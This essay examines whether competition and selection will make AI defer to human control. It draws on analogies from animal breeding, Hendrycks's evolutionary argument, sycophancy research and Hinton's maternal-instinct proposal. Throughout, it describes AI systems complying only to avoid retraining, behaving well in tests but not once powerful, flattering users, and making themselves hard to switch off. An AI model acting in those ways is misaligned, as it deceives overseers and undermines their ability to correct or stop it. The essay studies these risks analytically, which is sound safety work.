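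Competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust and regulators set standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power.

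Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand, while a general-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also can't read a neural network the way they read a blueprint. They answer that breeders were in the same position for thousands of years and still produced docile cattle without knowing that genes existed. That is true, but their own example of what could go wrong is worrying. Potato breeders sometimes produced a poisonous variety. People could discover this by eating the potatoes, but it would be dangerous to rely on the same kind of trial and error with a very capable AI.

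"Domesticated" also doesn't mean "safe". Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army may want AI that kills efficiently. Boudry replies that even a hostile state wouldn't want killer robots that attack their own makers. He is surely right about what states want, but their robots might attack them anyway.

Animal breeding has never removed resistance completely. Boudry concedes that dogs still bite, disobey and struggle at the vet's, and that cattle fight for their lives. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, explains that domestication typically makes a behaviour easier or harder to trigger without removing it. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of humans, the birds became calmer but were just as motivated to perch and bathe in dust.

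Boudry suggests that AI developers might aim for something more deferential than a dog, like the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that was bred to want to be eaten. But a language model starts with habits it learned from human writing, which are something like the wolf traits that remain in a dog.

#### Whether a clever animal could fool its breeder

One objection is that a system that knows which traits its breeders are looking for might fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection assumes the trait it was supposed to explain. They add that natural selection could be responsible only if the deception built up over many generations without developers ever noticing and selecting against it.

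The first answer overlooks that any goal that differs from the breeders' can give a system a reason to deceive them, even if the system isn't selfish. The waterworks model that complied only to avoid retraining is an example, and it could have picked up its goal by accident in a single round of training. The second answer is better, but it defends only the narrower claim that natural selection would not be to blame for a catastrophe caused by deceptive AI. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such catastrophes.

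### Christiano's argument from breeding humans

Dogs are much less clever than the people who breed them, so they are a poor guide to systems that may outthink their developers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a harder case, a programme that bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility. He thought the people it produced would quite likely be friendly and accept correction, at least within today's range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thought it would plausibly break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

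The argument is hopeful, but he expects the method to fail at some point, and he called his conclusion tentative. In the same post, he agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity. He also agreed that, at some level of ability, AIs with many different motives would behave well in training to keep their influence. But he argued that breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection, and that it doesn't support Yudkowsky's confidence that training will fail.

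The two had discussed this before, in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which criticised a plan for building a very capable system out of many weaker ones that people could trust. Christiano gave several reasons why AI training should go better than human evolution did. Trainers can set up situations in which the goal they want and similar goals would lead to different behaviour, or in which nobody seems to be watching. They can also use one AI to oversee another that is only slightly cleverer. He thought training an AI to accept correction was much closer to breeding an animal for docility than to breeding it to care about one precise thing. He saw a reasonable chance that, with basic methods, "humans could already breed a race of docile superhumans".

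Docility might be easier to instil than a complicated goal because it leaves more room for error. If the breeder gets the goal slightly wrong, the animal pursues the wrong goal, but if the animal accepts correction, the breeder can fix the mistake. Another commenter suspected that much of the disagreement was about whether this still works when the docility itself is imperfect. A system that mostly accepts correction might help its makers find the gaps in its docility, so that they shrink over time, or it might protect those gaps, so that they stay or grow.

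An objection in Yudkowsky's post also applies to breeding. Checking that a program solves a Rubik's Cube is much easier than checking that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending out phone signals. Similarly, a breeder can see that a person obeys but can't see whether there is anything else behind the obedience. Christiano accepted that this was a hard problem. He hoped to solve it with an overseer that was cleverer than the system in training and had some insight into its thinking, together with methods for finding when the system was most likely to behave badly. Animal breeders never had tools like these. If these tools work, AI training could be much better than breeding, but Christiano was describing research that still had to be done.

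His thought experiment also assumes a careful breeder. A human generation takes about 25 years, which would leave plenty of time to study each one before starting the next, but AI companies often release new models within months of each other and under commercial pressure. The thought experiment also leaves open what friendly creatures would do with much greater abilities. The generally optimistic post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with better owners, who love them more and play with them more. These dogs still have every trait their breeders selected for, including affection for their owners, but they replace those owners without permission.

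### The fox experiment

The best-known attempt to breed for docility began in Siberia in 1959. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know why domestic animals so often have floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. He suspected that these traits were correlated with tameness through a shared cause, so that selecting for one would change the others. Biologists call the whole set the domestication syndrome.

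Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most reacted to people with fear or aggression, and a few were more curious. An experimenter put a hand into each cage and recorded how the fox responded. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that the team bred only foxes that responded in a friendly way, such as by whining and wagging their tails. That came to about 5% of males and 20% of females in each generation. The team also occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

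Selection this strict can work quickly. Breeders estimate its effect with a simple equation:

R = h²S

S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that parents pass on. R is the change in the population's average in the next generation. Suppose foxes average 2 on a ten-point scale of tameness, the chosen parents average 6, and heritability is 0.3. The next generation will then average 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2. If the breeder keeps choosing parents that far above average, the population gains more than a point each generation.

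In the usual account, the foxes came to crave human attention within ten generations. Researchers also reported floppy ears, turned-up tails, white patches, a changed breeding season and a less active stress-hormone system. Many people took this as proof that tameness brings the whole domestication syndrome with it.

#### The foxes from Prince Edward Island

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Lord, Larson and colleagues traced the founding foxes of Belyaev's experiment back to fur farms in eastern Canada. Farmers on Prince Edward Island had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. They selected mainly for fur, but foxes that are terrified of people breed badly in captivity, and the island's foxes were unusually friendly. A photograph from 1922 shows the promoter Leo Frank holding one of his foxes in his arms. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start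 a fur industry in Russia. Geneticists analysed the maternal DNA of 24 foxes from Belyaev's experiment and found that all of it came from Canadian lines.

So the experiment didn't start with wild animals, and several of its famous results, such as the white patches already seen on the island, predated it. Some of the differences were also small. About 12% of the selected foxes had white patches and 9% had curled tails, against 1% of the unselected foxes for each trait. Ears that were late to stand up were rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. With so few founders, chance alone could produce even large genetic differences between the groups.

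Lyudmila Trut, who had worked on the experiment from the start, disputed the criticism. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports that she admitted only that less than 10% of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. Wright and colleagues, in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but thought the test for a domestication trait was too strict. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, replied that tameness is the one trait all domestic animals share, because people include it in the definition of domestication.

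The argument about ears and tails doesn't affect the finding about behaviour, which matters most here. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes inherit differences in social behaviour, and that selection changed behaviour within ten generations. They think it worked so quickly because some of the founders were already friendly. When Belyaev tried the same selection with wild river otters, few of them bred and he gave up. Selection works fastest when some of the population already has the trait. In this respect a language model looks more like a farm fox than an otter, since the human writing it learned from contains many examples of people who accept correction.

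Correlated traits are a problem in AI, whatever the truth about the foxes. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* mentions "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. A developer who selects for one trait may therefore change others unintentionally.

The foxes are also weak evidence about deference. Belyaev selected them for how they reacted to a person's hand while caged. He didn't select for obeying unwelcome orders, let alone when the fox could have escaped. The experiment shows that breeders can produce friendliness quickly, but friendliness alone would not ensure that an AI accepts shutdown.

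### Whether domestication requires human control

Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on people controlling reproduction. Many biologists define domestication similarly, but *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) rejects that definition. Between 76% and 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. Free-living pigs do about $800 million of damage a year in the United States, despite great efforts to get rid of them.

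Lord and colleagues also doubt that domestication usually began with a plan. Red junglefowl seem to have moved in with people because rice farming attracted them, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet. Even useful traits may have arisen without anybody choosing them. Archaeological measurements suggest that large grains, which help farmers, evolved because seedlings in crowded fields competed with each other.

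They propose that domestication is evolution in response to an environment that people have created, and that a population is domestic once it can't sustain itself anywhere else. By this definition house sparrows are domestic, although they don't obey people.

Lord and colleagues wrote their definition for living things, but under it, all of today's AI systems would count as domestic because they need chips, electricity and data centres. Feral AI systems, which would copy themselves without human control over which copies survived, would also count as domestic for as long as they depended on human infrastructure. Under Boudry and Friederich's definition, these systems would stop being domesticated as soon as they escaped that control.

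The two definitions of domestication describe different facts about AI, and neither amounts to deference. A system that depends on people's power stations, as a sparrow depends on people's grain, has a reason to keep them running but no reason to take orders from people. Control over a system's reproduction does let people select for deference, but they may not use it that way. Calling AI "domesticated" can hide this, because the word suggests tameness.

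### What people select when they select AI

Before Darwin introduced natural selection in the *Origin*, he described two ways in which people change animals. In methodical selection, a breeder has a particular result in mind. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best, and the breed changes without anyone planning it. Both happen in AI. A developer that trains a model to accept correction is selecting methodically. A customer who switches subscriptions to get a better assistant is selecting unconsciously, since they aren't trying to influence future models.

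Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which points to a weakness in their argument. Plane crashes are very visible, so passengers and regulators could push airlines towards safety. A chatbot's insults are visible too. But a system's willingness to accept shutdown when it could resist is almost never visible, because most systems are never in a position to resist.

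Breeders often can't measure the trait they want, so they have to select for another trait that they can measure. A standard formula predicts that, if the two traits are equally heritable, the unmeasured trait changes by r times as much as the measured one, where r is the genetic correlation between them and each change is counted in that trait's own standard deviations. If a breeder raises the measured trait by two standard deviations, the unmeasured one rises by 1.8 if r is 0.9, but by only 0.2 if r is 0.1.

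AI models have no genes, but developers face the same problem when they use tests to predict whether a model would obey in a real crisis. The test results would look the same whether the correlation between obedience in tests and obedience in a crisis was 0.9 or 0.1, and nobody knows what it is for very capable systems.

#### Drexler on selection for pleasing people

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, also compares AI with domestic animals in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), but draws a darker conclusion. He argues that what survives depends on what people select, and developers select parameters, designs, training methods and data for how well the resulting systems perform tasks. Like Heylighen, he concludes that an AI system won't by default have an animal's drive to survive, but he allows that other pressures, including economic ones, could produce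 such drives.

He expects selection to favour AI that is "useful and pleasing to humans", and he thinks this could end in catastrophe without any rebellion. His example is social media, where companies selected algorithms that held people's attention, and the result was addiction and polarisation. The algorithms had no goals of their own and did what the companies had selected them to do.

Drexler would keep people in charge by dividing up the work. Some AI systems would draft plans, others would criticise them, people would choose among them, and other systems would carry out limited tasks. Correction would then be a normal part of every project. This seems sensible, but it depends on people making good choices, and a system selected to please them may tell them that their favourite plan is best.

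### Sycophancy

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed in April 2025 how quickly selection for approval can go wrong. It flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update had made new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company went ahead with the release.

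Both sides can use this case. Boudry and Friederich could point out that OpenAI, as the breeder, noticed a bad trait and removed it within a week. Drexler could reply that the trait came from giving users what they rated highly. He could add that OpenAI noticed it because the flattery was so blatant, and that a milder version might have stayed.

Experiments suggest that people prefer sycophantic AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 leading models and humans responded to people who described something they had done. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and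 less willing to make amends. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

The last finding matters most for selection. If people return to the model that agrees with them, that model will be copied more, even though it gives them worse advice. The experiments measured what people said they would do after a short exchange, so they can't show how much sycophancy affects sales. People may get tired of flattery, and many pay for accuracy, especially at work. But a developer that relies on users' ratings will tend to get more sycophancy unless it deliberately selects against it.

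#### Why pleasing people is weaker than accepting correction

A sycophantic model can look very deferential because it apologises, agrees and changes its answer when someone objects. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then challenged their answers. The models gave way in about 58% of cases, changing from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of all cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. Those models are very old now, but the changes from right to wrong suggest that they were partly responding to pressure. Someone who saw only the changes from wrong to right would think that the models were good at accepting correction.

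Deference also requires honest reporting. In the waterworks example, a sycophantic system may agree that the readings look suspicious because the engineers clearly think so. Even if it then stops, it has withheld information they needed to decide well. Human control over AI depends on what the system tells its overseers, so a sycophantic system can weaken that control even if it obeys every order.

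An AI that learns to please its users may also fail to defer to those with legitimate authority over it. Suppose a developer orders a popular assistant to stop helping with something that users enjoy but that has turned out to be dangerous. Deferring to legitimate authority means stopping, but an assistant that has learned to seek its users' approval has a reason to look for a way around the order.

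Ordinary ratings can hardly correct this, because the occasions that reveal deference are so rare. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model over a million conversations. One version is slightly more flattering, which earns it an extra thumbs-up in 1% of them, or 10,000 in all. It also ignores instructions to stop, which loses it a thumbs-up each time, but those instructions come up in only 100 conversations, so it still finishes 9,900 ahead. A developer can prevent this by testing for deference separately and, as a methodical breeder would, rejecting any version that fails, even if customers prefer it.

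## The view that competition will favour AIs that do not defer

A developer that rejects the version its customers like best may lose them to a rival willing to sell it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this kind of competitive pressure will largely determine what AI becomes. He expects companies and armies to copy whichever AI agents help them win, and he expects those agents to be the least constrained.

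### From delegation to selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Some developers may build unselfish AIs, but he expects the selfish ones to outcompete them.

Hendrycks thinks AI agents will easily meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are variation, retention (Hendrycks's word for heredity) and differential fitness. He expects agents to vary because an army, a marketing department and a private user want different things from them, and some to spread faster because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to remove.

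Hendrycks then tells a story about how people might give up control. At first they check an AI's work carefully. After months without finding anything to correct, they start to see the checks as a waste of money. A company that used to write a detailed brief for every advertisement now tells its AI to plan a whole campaign. Later it gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire staff, because companies that refuse fall behind.

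Companies in the story also give their agents different rules. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk breaking the law only when the profits exceed the fines. Hendrycks expects the agent with looser rules to do better in general, because it has all of the strict agent's options and some extra ones.

Suppose a strict agent always obeys the law, while a looser one breaks it whenever it expects to profit. Each earns $100 per job, and one job in 20 offers a chance to make another $40 illegally. If regulators catch one offence in ten and the fine is $200, the expected fine is $20, so the looser agent gains an average of $20 from each chance, or $1 per job. If regulators catch three in ten, the expected fine is $60, so the looser agent obeys the law and earns the same $100 as the strict one. On average, the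 looser agent never earns less than the strict one, provided it judges the odds correctly and everyone else treats the two alike.

Either condition could fail. An agent that thinks regulators catch one offence in ten when they catch three will lose an average of $20 each time it breaks the law, and average $99 per job. Customers may also pay more for an agent that they know won't cheat. If they pay $2 more per job, the strict agent earns $102 and the looser one $101 at most. People often gain by giving up options in this way. A borrower who pledges a house as security gets a cheaper loan because the bank knows that the borrower can't easily walk away from the debt.

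Competition could favour deference for the same reason. A hospital might let an AI manage its drug supplies only if staff can stop it at any time, which would give an advantage to AIs that accept being stopped. But the hospital would need a way to tell which AIs would really stop, and it couldn't learn that from a sales demonstration.

Breaking the law is also different from refusing to defer. The looser agent does what its owner told it to do, and it may stop as soon as the owner asks. Hendrycks has another example that bears more directly on shutdown. One AI is easy to switch off, and another is so entangled with daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the entangled kind spreads. An AI might deliberately make itself hard to switch off, by persuading its operators that an easy off-switch makes it unreliable. It might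 also become hard to switch off just because it was useful and people built other systems around it.

### "Selfish" without a motive

Hendrycks calls an agent "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others. This information is genes in an animal, and in an AI it could be a set of parameters, a design or a pattern of behaviour that later systems copy.

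Selfishness in Hendrycks's sense does not require intention. Male lions know nothing about genes, but they often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. By one estimate, this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic in the ordinary sense, but Hendrycks counts it as a selfish carrier of information because its death protects relatives that share its genes. For the same reason, an AI that is selfish in his sense need not preserve itself or hoard power. It might spread its information more effectively by giving resources to many similar agents.

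This makes his argument different from the one about instrumental convergence. He thinks an AI obsessed with paperclips would fare badly among rivals without the obsession, so he worries less about a single fanatical machine than about a population in which harmful habits spread. Some of his examples involve no resistance to people at all:

| What the AI does | How that helps it spread | Whether it resists human control |
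|---|---|---|
| Does a job more cheaply than a person | Employers buy more of it | No |
| Pleads with users not to switch it off | Some of them feel sorry for it and protect it | It may sway them, with or without meaning to |
| Helps build a system that only AIs can run | Removing it becomes very expensive | No |
| Behaves well in tests and differently once it has power | It passes the tests | Yes |

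The definition is useful because it draws attention to unintended harm. But without the part about harming others, it would also cover deference. If people copy an AI because it accepts correction, accepting correction spreads that AI's information. Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that cocker spaniels have floppy ears and soft fur because breeders like cute dogs, and that saying the dogs' selfish genes manipulate breeders adds nothing to this simpler explanation.

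If "selfish" only means "good at spreading", natural selection favours selfishness by definition, and that implies nothing about human control. The premise is worrying only if the behaviour that spreads also harms people or weakens their control.

### Whether natural selection will dominate

In an appendix, Hendrycks partly anticipates Boudry and Friederich's complaint that he treats breeding as if it were blind selection. He argues that people who nominally control AI often have little real choice because they have to stay competitive. He counts selecting an AI to make it more competitive as natural selection, and by this standard nearly all industrial AI development already qualifies.

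That makes his first premise easier to accept, but it weakens the support for the second. Lions evolved to kill cubs without anyone deciding which lions bred. If natural selection includes a manager choosing the model that sells best, we would have to study what sells, rather than lions, to learn what it will produce.

The remaining claim in the first premise is that competition leaves little freedom to the people who choose. Hendrycks supports it with the history of AI, in which he sees developers repeatedly giving up transparency for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program based on deep learning, taught itself chess by playing against itself and could learn other games too, but its makers couldn't read its reasoning in the same way. Language models are even more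 capable and more opaque.

The trend is real, but it is weak evidence that competition forces developers to choose unsafe designs over safe ones. Developers had no transparent alternative that could write essays and hold a conversation. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a developer had a safer model of nearly equal ability and lost the market.

Hendrycks says that anyone who expects selection to be weak has to argue that AIs will adapt slowly, come in few kinds, and face little competition. AI companies plainly do compete hard. The variety is harder to judge, because thousands of businesses build their own agents but most build them on models from a few developers. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) sees some merit in Hendrycks's argument but thinks AI has little or none of what usually drives natural selection, such as large populations, a steady supply of truly new variants,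 and generations that reproduce and die. Lewontin's conditions don't require all of that. Still, selection is weaker when there are fewer variants, so the pressure on AI may be weaker than the word "evolution" suggests.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found his own paper so convincing. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked for a formal model of the kind that economists and evolutionary biologists routinely build. He also disliked some of the anecdotes, such as one about a dog in Paris that got a steak for rescuing a drowning child and then began pushing children into the Seine. Cowen thinks another, about people in colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, is probably false.

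Cowen wanted the model to include the fact that, at least early on, people will use and recommend the AIs that please them. He doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires a research assistant, and he doubts that most people would look for it in an AI.

Hendrycks discusses AIs that please people, but mostly as a danger, since an AI can gain users by only appearing useful. Cowen's point still improves the argument by moving attention from animals to customers. But it doesn't establish that customers will select for deference, because an assistant can be pleasant and hard-working without being willing to stop.

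People can also offer AIs contracts. Economists study how a "principal" can get good work from an "agent" whose effort it can't observe. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can charge it a fixed fee and let it keep everything it earns beyond that. The agent then bears the full cost of any slacking, so it works as hard as it would if the principal could observe its effort. Cowen suggests that people might get equally good results from AIs. If the AIs did no work, people would stop investing in them.

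Letting an agent keep every extra dollar would deal with laziness, but it could make the agent less likely to defer, because it would have a strong reason to carry on when its principal tells it to stop. The principal could add a large fine for disobedience, but this would deter an AI only if people could catch it and make it pay, and if it wanted something they could give or withhold.

Researchers have since built some of the models Cowen asked for, including the one by Harris in which AIs design their own successors. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models populations in which each belief has a score on alignment tests and a true value, which is the effect it will actually have. In this model, repeated testing can make deceptive beliefs universal in a population, which is a more precise version of Hendrycks's worry about AIs that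 only appear useful. Neither model can provide the missing facts about how much buyers prefer one kind of AI to another.

### Airlines, reactors and the buyers of AI

Boudry and Friederich's comparison with airlines and nuclear power helps show when competition is compatible with safety. Nuclear energy became one of the safest sources of power, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents. Early critics had predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would lower their safety standards.

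Hendrycks also uses the aviation example. He notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years, and credits the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to approve new aircraft before airlines can use them. He would like similar rules for AI. But many aviation rules came after crashes, and he doesn't want to wait for comparable AI accidents before making rules.

The two industries became safer for somewhat different reasons. Airline passengers can die in a crash, so they have a good reason to avoid careless airlines. Electricity customers usually can't tell which power station supplies them, and a meltdown mostly threatens people who live near the reactor. Nuclear safety therefore probably owes much more to regulators than to customers.

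Boudry and Friederich also cite analysts who think nuclear safety rules have become excessive and have held nuclear energy back. If they are right, reactors became safer, but people built fewer of them than they otherwise would have and burned more fossil fuel instead. A country with strict AI rules could likewise end up with very safe AI and a small share of the world market.

So it matters a great deal who is harmed when an AI fails. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that companies have an incentive to supply safe, accurate AI if consumers want it. This argument is most convincing when a failure would hurt the buyer and the buyer can tell which products are safe and accurate. A bank that could lose its licence will want an AI that stops when the compliance department objects, and so will a hospital that patients could sue.

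Buyers may choose badly even when they themselves would suffer from the choice. Heylighen expects selection to make AI submissive, and thinks the danger is that such AI will confirm its users' unhealthy beliefs. He cites reports of people who became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves, after encouragement from a chatbot designed to please them.

Other buyers care mainly about results. A fraudster wants an agent that gets money from strangers, and would prefer that it ignore its developer's attempts to stop it. A trading firm might prefer an agent that acts without asking, as long as other people would bear most of the losses from a market crash. Both still want the agent to obey *them*. Competition among such buyers could therefore produce AIs that obey their owners and ignore everybody else, including regulators.

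Armies want obedient weapons more than almost anyone else does, but they also have the strongest reason to give up control. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of their AIs if they give them more autonomy, but would certainly lose the war if they held back and the enemy did not. Each side may reasonably accept the 10% risk. If both do, and the risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control, and neither gains an advantage. Both would do better if they held back, but each has to trust the other to do so.

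### What competition did to safety promises

The conduct of AI companies in 2025 and 2026 gives some support to both sides. Companies correct faults that users notice, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. They also advertise their models as safe and reliable, which suggests that some buyers care about these qualities.

Their promises about rarer and more serious dangers have proved less stable. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what safeguards its most dangerous models need. The new version allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

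In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others went ahead. The argument may well be correct. Hendrycks predicted almost exactly this reasoning, in which a company that cares about safety decides that acting alone is too risky.

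These changes are better evidence for his first premise than for his second. They show that competition limits what developers feel able to do, but not that the models became more selfish or less willing to accept correction. A company could weaken a promise to pause while training its models to be more obedient.

Still, the pattern makes economic sense. A developer loses sales if its chatbot insults users, so it has a financial reason to fix the fault. But if it delays a model for six months to lower a small risk of catastrophe, it bears the whole cost while everyone in the world shares the benefit. Customers will pay for deference in ordinary use much more readily than for a slightly lower chance that an AI resists shutdown in a crisis.

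### Losing control to AIs that obey

People could also lose control even if AIs always deferred to them. Like Heylighen, Estep thinks that today's language models take their goals from their users. But the companies that own the models protect them from attack and theft, make them more capable, and obtain chips and electricity for them. These are nearly all the things that, according to the instrumental convergence argument, an AI would seek for itself. In Estep's account, people seek them on the AI's behalf and let it make more decisions as it improves.

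Estep's example is Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before early 2025. Anthropic delegated the work because that made development faster, and nothing in this example suggests that Claude manoeuvred for it. Estep expects competitors to delegate for the same reason.

This is close to Hendrycks's story about the marketing company, except that his story ends with selfish agents. Butler made much the same point about Victorian machinery. It is a serious problem for anyone who thinks deference is enough. An AI that runs a country's payments might shut down immediately on request, but the shutdown would also stop wages and food deliveries. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that consulting humans would eventually just slow AIs down, so an organisation that kept people involved would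 be slower.

Deference is still useful despite Estep's argument. If the payments AI accepts correction, people can order it to train a replacement, hand over its work gradually, or keep a slower system ready as a backup. Otherwise, they may have none of these options.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks suggests several remedies and admits that all are flawed. Some aim to prevent selection from producing selfish AI, and would undermine his second premise if they worked. Developers could give an agent an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and could use other AIs to inspect the agent for hidden plans. They could also have an AI consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which different ethical theories get seats according to how likely people think they are to be true. That might stop the AI from taking any one theory to an extreme, but an AI guided by a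 vote among theories would not necessarily accept correction by people.

He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that would act together against any AI that tried to seize power. This would make selfishness less advantageous, as police make theft less profitable. It would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if the group turned on humans. The proposal therefore needs some AIs that defer to humans from the start.

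His remaining remedies are meant to weaken his first premise by reducing competition or keeping humans in control of selection. He wants governments to regulate AI, and he opposes giving AIs rights for the next several decades, partly because rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs to keep. Denying them rights could be a grave wrong if some AIs turn out to be able to suffer, so he also asks developers to avoid building any that can.

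People who take the evolutionary argument seriously disagree about how much regulation the evidence justifies. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that the principle tends to leave out the harm of going without a technology. In his view, excessive fear of nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He is still open to regulating unacceptable risks from AI.

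Hendrycks gives most emphasis to cooperation between companies and between countries. He points out that rival states have signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and hopes that a shared danger will bring them together again. Compliance with an AI treaty would be harder to check. Boudry and Friederich note that nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few critical steps, such as enriching uranium. A company that wants a less constrained agent may only have to change a sentence in its instructions.

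## The view that nature shows how the stronger can serve the weaker

Treaties and inspections work only while people are strong enough to enforce them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep control of machines much smarter than themselves. He would rather give the machines a reason to look after people, and he thinks evolution shows that this is possible.

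### Hinton's mothers and LeCun's guardrails

Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that a baby controlling its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. As Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025), Hinton expects any clever AI agent to try to stay alive and gain control, since both help with almost any goal. He therefore wants developers to build something like a maternal instinct into AI, because he thinks it will replace people if it doesn't parent them.

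An AI that could rewrite its own code might delete its instinct to care for people. Hinton answered this objection in Tenerife in October 2026 by comparing the AI to a mother, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). A mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed, because she knows the baby would suffer. He thinks a superintelligence that cared about people would keep its instinct for the same reason. He has presented the idea as a direction for research more than a finished plan. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he called it "the best I can do here, so far" at a conference in Toronto. Nobody yet has a reliable method for training such an AI.

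LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI*, LeCun would design a system that can act only to carry out goals people set for it, and only within built-in limits he calls guardrails. For him, the two main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists more basic ones from the same post, such as a rule that a robot holding a kitchen knife must not swing its arm near people. LeCun compares all these guardrails to the instincts that evolution gave animals.

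The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests. Hinton has given up on submission and wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in TechCentral.ie, 2026). In the waterworks example, a motherly AI would keep the water flowing to the hospital whatever the engineers said. LeCun's system would have one guardrail requiring it to stop and another requiring it to continue, so its designers would have to decide in advance which takes priority, and the system would defer if they chose submission.

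Hinton's answer about rewriting code also has a drawback, because an AI that protects its instincts would protect flawed ones too. We admire a mother who would refuse a drug that made her indifferent to her child. But suppose developers try to instil care for people and get it slightly wrong, so that the AI cares about keeping people comfortable but not about letting them run their own lives. The AI would then resist the developers' attempts to correct the mistake.

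### Why parents care for their young

Most animals don't look after their young. A cod, for example, releases millions of eggs and swims away. Parental care tends to evolve where it greatly improves the survival of the young and where parents can direct it at their own offspring. Intelligence doesn't explain which species provide care, since earwig mothers guard their eggs and feed the hatchlings, while cuttlefish, which are far cleverer, lay their eggs and leave them.

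The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. His rule is that the help spreads when

rB > C

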